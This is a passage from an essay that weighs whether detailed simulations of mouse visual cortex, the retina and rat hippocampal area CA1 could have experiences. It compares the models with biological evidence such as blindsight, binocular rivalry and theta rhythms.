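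In 2022, Chen, Scherr and Maass trained the point-neuron network to do visual tasks, such as telling apart slightly different angles and noticing when an image changed. They adjusted the synapses with the same general method that trains artificial neural networks. The original model responds to pictures without using them for anything, so the training gave the network a new function. However, there is little reason to think that solving a task makes the network feel anything.

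### How much the shape of a neuron matters

Billeh and colleagues found that the version with point neurons and the version with dendrites had similar distributions of firing rates, for the questions they studied. The dendrites required much more calculation but changed the spikes surprisingly little. If spikes are all that matters for experience, this is a reason to take point neurons seriously.

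But the team tuned the synapses of each version separately. A synapse far out on a dendrite has a weaker effect on the cell body than one close to it, and tuning could make up for such differences in a model without dendrites. The result therefore shows that point neurons can produce similar firing rates given suitable synapses, but not that someone could swap the neurons in a finished network without changing its behaviour.

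The comparison also can't show whether active dendrites are important, because neither model includes them. Real dendrites can produce large electrical events of their own, but the dendrites of the multicompartment neurons are passive.

In a later study, *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations*, Rimehaug and colleagues revised the multicompartment version and compared it with electrical recordings from all depths of V1. Current flows into neurons at some depths, called sinks, and out at others, called sources. The team could change the pattern of sinks and sources with little effect on firing rates by moving synapses to different places on the dendrites. It could also change firing rates with little effect on that pattern by adjusting the strengths of synapses.

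Two networks can therefore fire at nearly the same rates while quite different currents flow through their cells. Point neurons have no dendrites, so the point-neuron version can't reproduce the pattern of currents along them at all. This counts against experience in point-neuron models only if experience depends on the currents themselves and not just on the spikes they lead to.

### Feedback and other missing parts

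In the same study, the team simulated V1's response to a flash of light. Input from the thalamus and recurrent connections within V1 explained the early sinks and sources, but the model got the later ones wrong until the team added feedback from higher visual areas, which receive signals from V1. Real V1 apparently also needs this feedback to produce the late part of its response.

No simulated higher area received the model's spikes and sent signals back, though, so the added feedback would have been the same however the V1 neurons had responded to the flash. The model thus has the effects of feedback on V1 without the exchange that produces them in an animal. This difference presumably matters under recurrent processing theory, which ties experience to such exchanges.

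The thalamus is missing in a similar way. Real LGN cells have their own voltages, can switch between steady and burst firing, and receive feedback from layer 6 of V1, but the filters that stand in for them have none of these features.

The Allen model's random background input is the same kind of noise whether the mouse is supposed to be alert, frightened or half asleep. The published model has no explicit neuromodulators. In 2010, Cristopher Niell and Michael Stryker found that many V1 neurons in mice more than double their responses to the same pattern when the animal starts to run. Other researchers have since linked this effect partly to acetylcholine and noradrenaline. The Allen model has no mechanism for this change. It was tuned to recordings from awake mice, but it represents wakefulness only as a set of target firing rates.

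### The whole mouse cortex on a supercomputer

In November 2025, a team from Japan and the Allen Institute presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, including V1 and the higher visual areas. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues described it in *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation*. It has more than 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, about twice as many of each as the larger Blue Brain model. It has 86 interconnected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025).

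The neurons are fairly detailed. Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side of the project, told the news site GeekWire that each consists of hundreds of compartments. According to the Japanese version of the University of Electro-Communications announcement, calcium levels inside the cells also change as current flows, and 15 types of ion channel open and close. The neurons are "perisomatic", according to the *Publication* page on the website of Neulite, the program that ran the simulation. In the Allen Institute's perisomatic models, the active channels are at the cell body and the dendrites are passive. In this respect the neurons are simpler than those of the 2015 Blue Brain model, which also has active channels along the dendrites.

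The Allen Institute supplied the data through its Cell Types Database, which contains electrical recordings and traced shapes of individual neurons, and its Connectivity Atlas, which shows where axons from each part of the brain go. To make such an atlas, researchers inject a virus that makes neurons in one place glow and then look for glowing axons elsewhere. This reveals how strongly one region projects to another, but not which neuron contacts which, so the atlas could not have supplied the simulation's 26 billion individual synapses. As in the Blue Brain models, the wiring can at best be typical of the species.

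The full simulation ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes, each roughly equivalent to a separate computer. There were about 60 simulated neurons per node. Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds. Arkhipov said that even much smaller simulations with this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

These are achievements in computing, and Arkhipov presented them that way. While explaining that a monkey brain of 6 billion neurons could fit on the same machine, he told GeekWire that being able to simulate a brain at this scale "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate", and that biological realism would take much more data and modelling.

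Arkhipov also said that the mouse simulation lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. The Allen Institute released an animation of the simulated cortex "in resting state", with each neuron flashing as it fires. The animation does not show the cortex of a resting mouse, which also has a thalamus, a brainstem that regulates how awake it is, and a body that sends signals to its brain. The cortex contains only about 10 million of the roughly 70 million neurons in a real mouse's brain.

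Unlike the V1 models, the whole-cortex simulation lets cortical areas affect each other. Activity in V1 can reach a simulated higher area, change what happens there and return, so modellers don't have to prepare the feedback in advance. This makes the simulation a better candidate for experience than V1 alone on any theory that requires exchanges between areas of cortex.

The announcements cover the simulation's size, detail and speed, but no one has yet shown that the exchanges resemble those in a mouse. One useful test would be to present a flash of light to the V1 part and see whether the late sinks and sources appear by themselves, now that the higher areas are included and can produce feedback. If they did, that would be much better evidence of likeness than the number of neurons.

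*Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex* describes another group's spiking model of the mouse neocortex, similar in scope and with connections based on Allen Institute data. The researchers stimulated all the neurons in layer 4 and measured the waves that spread across the cortex. No mouse receives a stimulus like that, but the experiment examines what the connections between areas do, which we can't learn by counting synapses.

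### Networks that copy the responses without the circuit

If researchers only want to predict what V1 neurons will do, they can train an artificial neural network on recordings of many neurons in a mouse watching films, which is easier than modelling the neurons' ion channels. Some call such a network a "digital twin" of the mouse's visual cortex.

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network on data from several mice. The network receives the film shown to a mouse, along with measurements of the animal's eyes and running. It estimates which part of the film the animal is looking at, and a large shared core extracts visual features, such as edges and motion. For each recorded neuron, a small final stage combines some of these features to predict its activity. The core also works for new mice, with only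 a little data from each. The network also predicted responses to kinds of images that were absent from its training data, such as moving dots.

The training data limit what such a network could copy. Bae and colleagues measured activity through a protein that glows when calcium enters a neuron, which happens when the neuron fires, and they extracted the signals only from cell bodies. A network trained on these signals has no information about the voltage in a dendrite, and nothing in its training requires it to calculate one.

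Its predicted neurons also don't affect each other. Deleting a group of inhibitory neurons from the Allen model makes the excitatory neurons they inhibited fire more, but deleting the same neurons' outputs from the trained network doesn't change any other prediction. The core has internal connections that carry information from one moment to the next, but its units don't correspond to cells in the mouse.

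The trained network does, however, take account of pupil size and running speed, which the Allen model leaves out. It can therefore predict that a neuron will respond more strongly when the mouse runs, even though it has no acetylcholine or anything that works like it. The trained network could easily match recordings better than the Allen model, but it would be odd to conclude from this that it was more likely to see.

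The argument from likeness in the first section therefore gives almost no reason to think that trained predictors have experiences. Someone who thinks artificial neural networks can be conscious might still worry about these predictors, but would have the same reason to worry about a network of similar design that predicts the weather.

### Whether activity in V1 is part of seeing

Even a perfect model of V1 might have no visual experience if V1 only prepares information for other areas. Francis Crick and Christof Koch argued this in a 1995 paper, *Are we aware of neural activity in primary visual cortex?* Koch later co-authored both Allen V1 models.

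Crick and Koch proposed that the purpose of visual awareness is to give the parts of the brain that plan and carry out voluntary actions the best available interpretation of a scene. The neurons whose activity we are aware of should therefore connect directly to those parts, which are at the front of the brain. In macaque monkeys, V1 has no such connections. From this, they concluded that we are not directly aware of what happens in V1, although we need it to see, much as we need our eyes.

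The first premise is weak because information can reach the front of the brain through several steps, and it's not obvious why experience should occur only at the last of them. A more important problem for the Allen models is that some V1 neurons in mice send axons directly to the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region. Even if the anatomical argument works for monkeys, it may not apply to mice.

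Better support for Crick and Koch comes from experiments in which V1 seems to register something that a person can't see. In 2001, Sheng He and Donald MacLeod showed people stripes so fine that they looked uniformly grey. Afterwards, the viewers were less sensitive to visible stripes at the same angle. Neurons that respond to particular angles must have adapted to stripes that the viewers did not experience, and in the human visual pathway such neurons first appear in V1.

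Experiments on binocular rivalry support the same conclusion. When researchers show each eye a different picture, people usually see one for a few seconds and then the other, though neither picture changes. David Leopold and Nikos Logothetis trained monkeys to report which picture they saw. Only about a fifth of the neurons they recorded in V1 and neighbouring V2 changed their firing with the report. In a later visual area that responds to complex objects, the share was around nine in ten.

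In brain scans of people, however, Alex Polonsky and colleagues found in 2000 that activity in V1 rose and fell with what people saw during rivalry. The results probably differ because scans measure blood flow, which reflects signals arriving in an area as well as the spikes it sends. When Alexander Maier and colleagues used both methods on the same part of V1 in monkeys, the scan signal dropped as a picture disappeared from view, while the neurons' firing barely changed. The Allen simulations of sinks and sources show how this could happen, since input to the dendrites can change with little effect on firing rates. Perhaps other areas determine what the animal sees and then send signals about it to V1.

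The main evidence on the other side comes from people with damage to V1. They typically say that they see nothing in the part of their visual field that the damaged area served. Yet some can point to a light there, or say which way it moved, far more often than chance would predict, while insisting that they are guessing. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz, who began studying a patient known as DB in the 1970s, called this blindsight. Signals that bypass V1 can evidently reach other visual areas and guide behaviour, but they don't produce normal visual experience.

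This suggests that V1 is important, but it's compatible with what Crick and Koch said, because losing V1 also deprives the later areas of most of their input, as losing the eyes does. Some experience may also survive without V1. GY, another much-studied patient, sometimes reported awareness of fast movement on his blind side. In 2007, Juha Silvanto and colleagues got him to see flashes there by magnetically stimulating a motion area on both sides of his brain. This result is at most suggestive, because he is one person and his V1 was intact on the other side.

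A stronger argument that V1 takes part in visual experience is based on the timing of its activity. V1 neurons keep responding after the first signals have passed to higher areas. This later activity depends on feedback from those areas, and it often corresponds more closely to what a person or animal reports seeing. Interrupting the feedback can make a stimulus harder to see. On this view, V1 takes part in visual experience only while it is exchanging signals with higher areas.

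If Crick and Koch are right, the Allen V1 models have no visual experience however accurate they become, because activity in real V1 isn't experience either. If experience requires V1 to exchange signals with higher areas, the models still don't have it, since one version has no feedback from those areas and the other receives it from outside the model. A model of V1 alone could have visual experience only if recurrent activity within V1 were enough. Nobody has found a patient who could settle whether it is, because a V1 cut off from the rest of the brain couldn't affect what the patient said.

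## Models of the retina

The retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, grows out of the same part of the embryo as the forebrain, and anatomists count it as part of the central nervous system. A model of the retina doesn't need noise or artificial spikes to keep it active, because modellers can supply its natural input, light, with a film. The living retina also receives very little input from the rest of the brain, so a retina in a dish has lost much less input than a piece of cortex in a dish. Few researchers think the retina has experiences, which makes it a useful check on arguments about simulated cortex.

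### How the retina processes light

Photoreceptors turn light into changes in voltage and pass the signal to bipolar cells, which pass it to ganglion cells. Bipolar cells come in the same ON and OFF types as the filters in the Allen model. The ganglion cells' axons form the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres for each human eye. Most other neurons in the retina release more or less transmitter as their voltage goes up or down, instead of firing spikes.

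Horizontal and amacrine cells carry signals sideways. Horizontal cells collect signals from many photoreceptors and inhibit them in return, so the retina responds more to the contrast between a spot and its surroundings than to the spot's brightness. Amacrine cells receive signals from bipolar cells and inhibit bipolar cells, ganglion cells and each other. Gap junctions also connect neighbouring cells, mostly of the same type.

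Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, says the retina has about 100 types of neuron, though some recent estimates reach 140. These include about 40 types of ganglion cell, which respond to different things. One type fires when an object moves against its background but not when the whole scene shifts, as happens whenever the eye moves.

Meister argues that one fairly simple model accounts for most of this variety. Each bipolar cell takes a weighted sum of the light that has recently fallen on a small patch of the retina, much like the filters that feed the Allen V1 models. In the simplest version, its synapse passes on increases in the signal and blocks decreases. The ganglion cell adds up what it gets from many bipolar cells:

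G = Σ w max(0, B)

Here B is the signal in a bipolar cell, w is the strength of its connection, and G is the response of the ganglion cell.

Suppose a bright stripe falls on one bipolar cell and a dark stripe on its neighbour, so that their signals are +3 and −3, and both connections to the ganglion cell have a strength of 1. If the ganglion cell simply added the signals, they would cancel, and the cell would respond as if to a plain grey screen. Because the synapse blocks the −3, the total is 3, and it is still 3 if the stripes swap places. The ganglion cell can therefore respond to patterns much finer than the area it covers.

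### Filter models

*Virtual Retina* (Wohrer, Kornprobst and Viéville, 2007) describes a program that turns a film into the spikes of up to 100,000 ganglion cells. The program simulates only the ganglion cells individually, as integrate-and-fire neurons. It represents each earlier layer as a continuous map, with a value at every point of the retina. In one demonstration with 90,000 ganglion cells, it took about 130 seconds to process 1.2 seconds of film.

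The model's main addition to earlier filter models is contrast gain control, which makes the retina less sensitive when contrast is high. The bipolar signal V follows the equation:

dV/dt = I − gV

V is the bipolar cell's signal, I is its input from photoreceptors and horizontal cells, and g is the strength of its leak, which amacrine cells increase when V is large. For steady input that is uniform over a wide area, one of the team's settings gives g = 5 + 100V². An input of 0.6 then produces a signal of 0.1, because g is 6 and the total leak, 6 × 0.1, balances the input. An input of 1.8 raises g to 9 and the signal to 0.2. Tripling the input therefore only doubles the signal, and the stronger leak also makes the signal settle sooner.

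Wohrer and colleagues compared the model with two classic experiments on cats. In one, a ganglion cell in an anaesthetised cat responded earlier to stronger contrast, and its response grew less than proportionally. The model's response did the same. The model also reproduced the difference, seen in the other experiment, between "X" cells, in which the effects of light and dark stripes can cancel out, and "Y" cells, in which they can't. But one second after a grey screen replaced the stripes, the real X cells' firing still depended on the earlier stripes, while the model's cells had all returned to the same rate.

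These comparisons concern the shapes of response curves, and the team chose some of the settings to fit those curves. They show that the mechanism can produce the effects, but they don't measure how well it would predict a new cell's spikes. Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018) measured prediction directly in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*. Their models with two stages of filters predicted ganglion cells' spikes 53 percent better than models with one. The first-stage filters resembled bipolar cells, although the researchers had fitted the models only to ganglion cells.

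Engineers also build filter models into hardware. *Programmable Silicon Retina on Pixel Processor Array* (2026) describes one for an image sensor with a small processor at each pixel. The model includes contrast gain control and integrate-and-fire ganglion cells. It would be strange to worry about the welfare of this sensor but not of an ordinary camera, and this also applies to Virtual Retina, which does much the same calculation.

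### Networks trained on ganglion cells

McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, recorded from the ganglion cells of tiger salamanders while showing the retinas flickering noise and photographs that jittered to mimic small eye movements. They trained a three-layer artificial neural network to predict the responses. Its predictions for images left out of the training were nearly as accurate as possible, given that a cell's response to the same stimulus varies each time.

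Models with one stage of filters did much worse, especially on the photographs. The network made better predictions after training on 25 minutes of recordings than a simpler model did after 60, even though the network had about 150,000 adjustable numbers and the simpler models had about 4,000.

This network has no membranes or synapses, but it is a little closer to the tissue than the trained predictors of mouse V1 in the previous section. Some of its units respond positively and others negatively to the same image, and the timing of these opposed responses produces short, precise bursts. The timing of excitation and inhibition seems to produce such bursts in a real retina too.

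The network's filters also cover only 400 milliseconds, while a real retina adapts over seconds or tens of seconds. When McIntosh and colleagues added a recurrent layer that could use the previous ten seconds, the network began to adapt gradually to changes in contrast. Its predictions for natural scenes were about as accurate as before, so the usual test hadn't shown that this slow adaptation was missing.

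### Biophysical models

Biophysical models usually represent fewer cells in more detail. Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) present Jaxley, a simulator that can adjust thousands of biological quantities at once to fit recordings. They used it to model one type of ganglion cell in mice, with six kinds of ion channel spread over the cell body and dendrites. They modeled the photoreceptors as a simple filter and the bipolar cells as point neurons.

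The team trained this model on 15,000 pairs, each with a noise image and the calcium measured in the dendrites. On new images, the average correlation between predicted and measured calcium was 0.25, and the best was 0.51. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variance, though some of the rest is presumably noise in the recordings. The model did better at reproducing where the signals occurred. When the team stimulated one branch of the model cell, the calcium signal stayed near that branch, as it does in the real cell.

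Other detailed models simulate starburst amacrine cells, which help the retina detect the direction of movement. *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* uses an older simulator, Neuron-C, to divide one macaque starburst cell into about 300 compartments, with input from 70 simulated bipolar cells. *Realistic retinal modeling unravels the differential role of excitation and inhibition* (Ezra-Tsur, Amsalem and colleagues, 2021) presents software built to study the same kind of cell with a more complete set of inputs.

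A few models cover more tissue. *Retinal ganglion cells undergo cell type—specific functional changes in a computational model* describes a patch 0.3 millimetres wide, with 11,138 cells of nine types, including 4,149 cones and 1,442 ganglion cells. The cells have no dendrites. *Macular* (2025) presents a simulator that can connect layers of bipolar, amacrine and ganglion cells to a simplified V1, which receives the ganglion cells' firing rates as input.

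In *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation*, Lotlikar, Tanoh and colleagues (2026) fitted multicompartment models to 198 macaque ganglion cells, aiming to speed up the calibration of retinal implants for blind people. In tests on 37 of the cells, the models correctly predicted whether a combination of electrical pulses would make the cell fire 90.6 percent of the time, compared with 85.8 percent for a simple rule that treats each electrode separately. The team calls the result a "digital twin" of a neural circuit, but the simulated cells have no synapses between them and do not respond to light, so the accuracy of these predictions is little evidence that the model does what a retina does.

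The main example of each kind of model leaves out a good deal:

| | Wohrer and colleagues | McIntosh and colleagues | Deistler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Simple; misses slow effects | To contrast, with the added recurrent layer | None in the photoreceptors |
| Dopamine | None | None | None |
| Gap junctions | Only as blurring between nearby points | None | None |
| Eye movements | Small random ones | Jitter in the photographs | None |
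| Anything that receives the output | None | None | None |

In a living retina, certain amacrine cells release dopamine, which changes how easily current flows through gap junctions and helps the retina switch between night and day vision. *A Computational Study on the Role of Gap Junctions* examines part of this system in a small network of simulated rods, cones and other cells. Because the retina makes its own dopamine, it keeps this neuromodulator when removed from the eye, whereas isolated cortex loses most of its supply of neuromodulators.

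### What the retina contributes to seeing

If a stroke destroys V1 on both sides of the brain, a person with healthy eyes usually reports seeing nothing, apart from the occasional remnants of vision described in the previous section. Their pupils still shrink in bright light, a reflex that bypasses V1, so their retinas must still be sending signals. Retinal activity alone is therefore not enough for the person to see.

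People can also have visual experiences without working retinas. The dreams of people who have lost their sight are better evidence for this than those of sighted people, whose retinas stay active in the dark. In 2014, Amani Meaidi and colleagues reported that people who went blind later in life still had visual dreams, though the longer they had been blind, the less vivid the dreams were. People blind from birth reported none. Perhaps the brain needs signals from the eyes to develop visual experience but can later produce it without them.

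Stimulating the visual cortex can make blind people see flashes of light. In 1968, Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin described a blind woman who saw small spots of light when they passed current through electrodes on the surface of her visual cortex. In 2021, Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported on a woman who had been blind for 16 years. With 96 electrodes in her visual cortex, she could recognise some letters from the pattern of spots.

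Mammals also have very few fibres running from the brain to the retina, whereas pigeons have roughly 10,000 for each eye. The few in mammals may still have some effect. In 2020, Sylvia Schröder and colleagues found that the firing of some ganglion cells in mice changed with the animal's arousal, even when the amount of light reaching the retina did not. But no known route would let a mammal's brain send a picture back to the eye. If experience requires an exchange of signals like the one between V1 and other visual areas, the retina lacks it.

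Retinal activity is also a poor match for what people see. Each eye movement sweeps the image across the retina, yet the scene appears to stay still. The blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, has no photoreceptors, but people don't normally notice a hole in the scene there.

### Whether the retina could have experiences of its own

This evidence shows that a person can have visual experiences without a retina, and that a working retina isn't enough to give a person any. It doesn't rule out that the retina has experiences of its own, since the person couldn't report them. Someone with a destroyed V1 would say "I see nothing" even if their retina had experiences, because speech depends on what reaches the rest of the brain.

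Suppose someone thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a retina has its own experiences, and then learns that damage to the cortex can cause blindness. The estimate should stay at 2 percent, because a patient with this damage is just as likely to report being blind whether or not the retina has experiences. Dreams and the flashes people see when electrodes stimulate the cortex shouldn't change the estimate either, because they are evidence about what the brain can do.

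Split-brain patients give some reason to consider the possibility of unreported experience. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, the right half often can't say what it has seen, but it can pick out the correct object with the left hand. Many researchers conclude that the right half still has experiences, even though the half that speaks can't report them.

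The retina gives no comparable sign. It can't point, and it doesn't pursue anything or choose between actions. Its output depends almost entirely on recent light and its own state of adaptation. This is a fair reason to think experience less likely in a retina than in half a brain, but it isn't decisive, because a system might have experiences without being able to act on them, as a completely paralysed person can.

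Being able to explain what tissue does without mentioning experience is not evidence that the tissue has no experiences. We may already be able to explain the retina this way, and Meister notes that researchers can predict many new findings from the model they already have. Neuroscientists may one day explain the cortex just as well, and that wouldn't show that people feel nothing.

A better reply is that the same doubt would apply to much of the body. After a complete injury to the spinal cord, a person's leg may still pull away from a pinch that they can't feel. The cut-off part of the cord might feel it, but doctors don't usually treat that part as if it were in pain. The gut also has an extensive network of neurons, which can keep working when cut off from the brain. Anyone who takes experience in the retina seriously because nobody can rule it out should take these cases seriously too.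 The lack of disproof is therefore a weak reason for concern, though it remains possible that some of these systems have experiences.

The main reason to doubt that retina models have experiences is theoretical. In people, reported experience seems to go with certain kinds of brain activity, such as exchanges between areas of cortex, or signals that become available for speech, memory and planning. An isolated retina has neither. These findings concern only experiences that people can report, so they aren't direct evidence about a retina, which can't report anything. The same problem arises for every system that can't report, including the cortical simulations. We can only judge such systems by extending theories from the cases we can test, and under most leading theories the retina is unlikely to have experiences. Integrated information theory may be an exception, since it may imply that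 some laterally connected grids are conscious.

The retina probably has no experiences. Theories and comparisons support this conclusion, but the fact that people can see without a retina adds very little support.

### The retina as a comparison case

Researchers routinely keep living retinas in dishes and treat them as tissue rather than as subjects. Lotlikar and colleagues used retinas from macaques that other laboratories had killed under anaesthesia. They state that they performed no experiments on live animals, although the retinas were still alive and responded to light. Treating retinas this way is a convention rather than a finding about the retina, but few people object to it.

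The retina has many of the features that might make a simulated piece of cortex seem likely to have experiences. It has many neurons of many types, sideways connections, feedback loops and neuromodulators, and when isolated it goes on responding to images much as it would in an animal. If these features were enough for experience, the living retina would have it too. Someone who thinks that the Blue Brain column may have experiences but a retina doesn't therefore has to point to some other feature.

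Many of the retina's sideways connections are inhibitory, and its signals mostly run one way, from photoreceptors to ganglion cells. In the cortex, many excitatory neurons excite each other, and a local group can stay active after the stimulus has gone. A theory that ties experience to this kind of activity can favour cortical models over retinal ones without inconsistency.

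## Full-scale models of hippocampal area CA1

The hippocampus, a curved structure on the inner side of each temporal lobe, helps animals remember events and keep track of where they are. CA1 is its main output area, and two groups have built models of the rat's CA1 with roughly as many neurons as the real one. CA1 is more like the retina than the cortex in that its pyramidal cells rarely excite each other. Most of its activity therefore depends on signals from outside, which the modellers have to supply.

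### What CA1 does and where its input comes from

In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some neurons in a rat's hippocampus fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. Many CA1 pyramidal cells are these "place cells".

CA1 has two main sources of input. Axons called Schaffer collaterals come from CA3, a neighbouring area whose pyramidal cells excite each other a great deal. Other axons come directly from the entorhinal cortex, which passes on signals from much of the rest of the cortex. The medial septum, a small structure near the front of the brain, sends acetylcholine and rhythmic inhibition. CA1 sends its output to the adjacent subiculum and to many other regions. *Gather your neurons and model together* (Diamantaki and Papoutsi, 2024) calls CA1 both an integration hub and the output node of the hippocampus.

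When a rat walks around or is in REM sleep, the voltage in the fluid around its CA1 neurons rises and falls 4 to 12 times a second. This is the theta rhythm, and each type of neuron tends to fire at its own point in the cycle. Many researchers think theta helps organise memories, but they disagree about what starts it. Both groups of modellers used it as the main test of their models.

### A rhythm from random input

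In *Interneuronal mechanisms of hippocampal theta oscillations in a full-scale model*, Bezaire, Raikov and colleagues (2016) asked whether CA1 could produce theta by itself. Their model has 338,740 neurons. Of these, 311,500 are pyramidal cells, each divided into 200 compartments, and the rest are inhibitory neurons of eight types with simpler shapes. The average pyramidal cell in the model receives about 12,000 synapses from CA3 but only about 200 from other CA1 pyramidal cells.

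The model replaces CA3 and the entorhinal cortex with 454,700 artificial sources, which send spikes at random times through synapses placed where axons from those areas end. When each source fired 0.65 times a second on average, the network began to oscillate at 7.8 hertz (Hz, or cycles a second) almost immediately, although its input had no rhythm.

Bezaire and colleagues suggest that in each cycle, pyramidal cells fire together and excite certain inhibitory neurons, which then silence the pyramidal cells for part of the cycle. As the inhibition wears off, a few pyramidal cells start to fire and help recruit others, until enough are firing to set off the inhibition again.

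The rhythm disappeared when the input was weaker, and it weakened and sped up when the sources fired more than about 0.8 times a second. It also disappeared when the team removed the few connections between pyramidal cells, or gave all the inhibitory neurons the same electrical properties. Silencing the neurogliaform cells, a less common inhibitory type, reduced the rhythm's strength to about one percent of normal.

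Neurogliaform cells act partly through GABA-B receptors, which produce slow, long-lasting inhibition. Removing these receptors weakened theta severely. The team could restore theta with fast receptors alone, but only by making them almost 300 times stronger than normal, which is unrealistic for a synapse.

The model's pyramidal cells fired about six times a second, more than real ones usually do in a living rat. When the team added inhibition to match counts of synapses on real pyramidal cells, only one percent of the simulated cells were active, at 1.8 spikes per second, which was closer to recordings. The runs were short, and simulating four seconds took about four hours on roughly 3,000 processors.

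Theta is poor evidence of experience, because it also occurs in anaesthetised rats. Bezaire and colleagues used recordings from anaesthetised animals to check when each type of neuron fired, because those recordings were the most complete. Five of the seven types of inhibitory neuron they could check fired at similar points in the theta cycle in the model and in the animals. This is evidence that the model's wiring is realistic, but a circuit can evidently produce this pattern in an unconscious animal.

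### The Blue Brain model of CA1

The Blue Brain Project and laboratories in Italy, Hungary and Britain built the second model, described in *Community-based reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model of the rat hippocampus* (Romani, Antonietti and colleagues, 2024). They placed 456,380 neurons in a digital atlas that follows the curved shape of the real CA1, whereas Bezaire's model arranges its neurons in a simple block.

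The method was much the same as for the Blue Brain models of somatosensory cortex, but the team started from only 43 traced neurons of 12 types. Only one of the traced pyramidal cells had a reasonably complete axon within CA1. The axons of the model's roughly 400,000 pyramidal cells are therefore all variations on that one.

About 821 million synapses connect the model's neurons to each other. More than 9 billion others, 92 percent of the total, belong to 267,238 axons from CA3. The Blue Brain column of cortex lacks most of the synapses that real tissue receives from outside. The CA1 model includes a large share of its outside synapses but not the CA3 cells that would send signals through them, so the experimenter decides when each CA3 axon fires.

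Romani and colleagues tested the model's version of this pathway against an experiment on hippocampal slices. In both, the number of CA1 neurons that fired rose almost in proportion to the number of CA3 axons stimulated, because the axons also excite inhibitory neurons that limit the response. With inhibition blocked, both responses rose steeply and soon reached their maximum. This is good evidence that the model's CA1 responds realistically to a single volley of spikes from CA3, at least under slice conditions.

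### How the model represents acetylcholine

This model includes a neuromodulator, acetylcholine, from the start, unlike the Allen models or the published Blue Brain models of cortex. Romani and colleagues collected measurements from experiments in which researchers had applied acetylcholine, or drugs that act like it, to tissue in a dish. These chemicals mainly made neurons fire more easily and synapses release less transmitter.

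For the first effect, the simulation injects an extra current I into every neuron:

I = 0.567 A^0.436 / (100^0.436 + A^0.436)

A is the concentration of acetylcholine in micromolar, and I is in nanoamperes. For the second, it reduces the probability U that a synapse releases transmitter from its normal value, U₀:

U = U₀ / (1 + (A/4.541)^0.576)

Acetylcholine makes the neurons more excitable but weakens their influence on each other. At 1 micromolar of acetylcholine, each neuron receives about 67 picoamperes, a little more than the electrode supplied in the first section's example, and its synapses release transmitter at 71 percent of the normal probability. At 100 micromolar, the current is about 284 picoamperes and the release probability falls to 14 percent of normal.

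The team applied a wide range of concentrations to a cylinder cut from the model, with calcium at the level typical of a slice, and found three kinds of activity:

- Below 50 micromolar, the neurons' voltages rose but their firing hardly changed.
- At 100 and 200 micromolar, the neurons fired steadily and increasingly in step, with rhythms between 8 and 16 Hz. The rhythm was strongest at 200.
- At 500 and 1,000 micromolar, the shared rhythm weakened. By then the second equation leaves synapses with only about 4 to 6 percent of their normal release probability, which probably explains why the neurons coordinated less.

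When Romani and colleagues later imitated conditions in a living animal, they used acetylcholine concentrations of 0 to 5 micromolar, the range they considered biologically plausible. Within that range, acetylcholine alone barely affected how much the network fired. The second kind of activity begins at 20 times the top of the range, so the three kinds should not be read as sleep, waking and something beyond waking.

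The equations are also a crude substitute for real acetylcholine. They add the same current to every neuron and weaken every synapse by the same proportion, whatever its type. They account for only about two thirds of the variation in the measurements. The model doesn't include noradrenaline, serotonin or dopamine, and it has no medial septum to control acetylcholine release. In the brain, acetylcholine levels change between waking and the stages of sleep, but in the simulation they stay where the experimenter sets them.

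### What the larger model needed to produce theta

Romani and colleagues first looked for a source of theta within CA1, but none of the methods they tried produced a regular theta rhythm. Letting synapses release transmitter spontaneously produced irregular activity across many frequencies. Random spikes from CA3, much like Bezaire's input, produced an irregular rhythm faster than theta. Changing the simulated calcium and potassium around the neurons sometimes produced a rhythm of 10 to 12 Hz, but it came and went, and it appeared only within a narrow range of settings.

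The team then supplied the rhythm through CA3, by making its axons more likely to fire at one point in each theta cycle. CA1 followed the rhythm, but how strongly depended on the calcium concentration. At 2 millimolar, as in a slice, the pyramidal cells fired 0.25 times a second on average. At 1 millimolar, the level the team used for a living animal, they fired about 0.00018 times a second, or once every 93 minutes or so. All the pyramidal cells together would have produced about 70 spikes a second, compared with around 100,000 at the higher calcium level.

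Activity at the lower calcium setting, which the team calls "in vivo-like", was nothing like that of a living hippocampus. Neurons fired so rarely that the team analysed only the slice-like simulations further. A likely reason is that the model lacks other input that keeps real CA1 neurons closer to their firing threshold. If experience depends on neurons being active, these runs are among the least likely in the literature to involve any experience, even though the model includes CA1's full number of neurons and its largest source of input.

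Even at the higher calcium level, the timing of the cells' firing was unrealistic. Pyramidal cells fired first and nearly all the inhibitory types followed at about the same point in the cycle, whereas their timing is more varied in a living rat.

The most successful method imitated the medial septum. In the cylinder again, with calcium at 1 millimolar, the team gave every neuron a steady current strong enough to bring it at least to its firing threshold, and added a small effect of acetylcholine. They then inhibited one class of inhibitory neurons eight times a second. Each time these neurons fell silent, they stopped inhibiting the pyramidal cells. A strong, stable theta rhythm appeared at the same frequency.

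The neurons now formed two groups that fired at opposite points in the cycle. The timing of pyramidal cells and two inhibitory types closely matched recordings from living animals, but three other inhibitory types were off by more than a quarter of a cycle. All of them fired less than in a living animal.

This supports the view that the septum helps drive theta in animals. But the experimenters chose and imposed the frequency, and they supplied the steady current that kept the network active, so the result is weak evidence that the model generates lifelike activity on its own.

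### Why the two models disagree

Bezaire's and Romani's models represent the same tissue at about the same size, but only Bezaire's produced theta oscillations from random input. Romani and colleagues give two reasons to doubt Bezaire's result.

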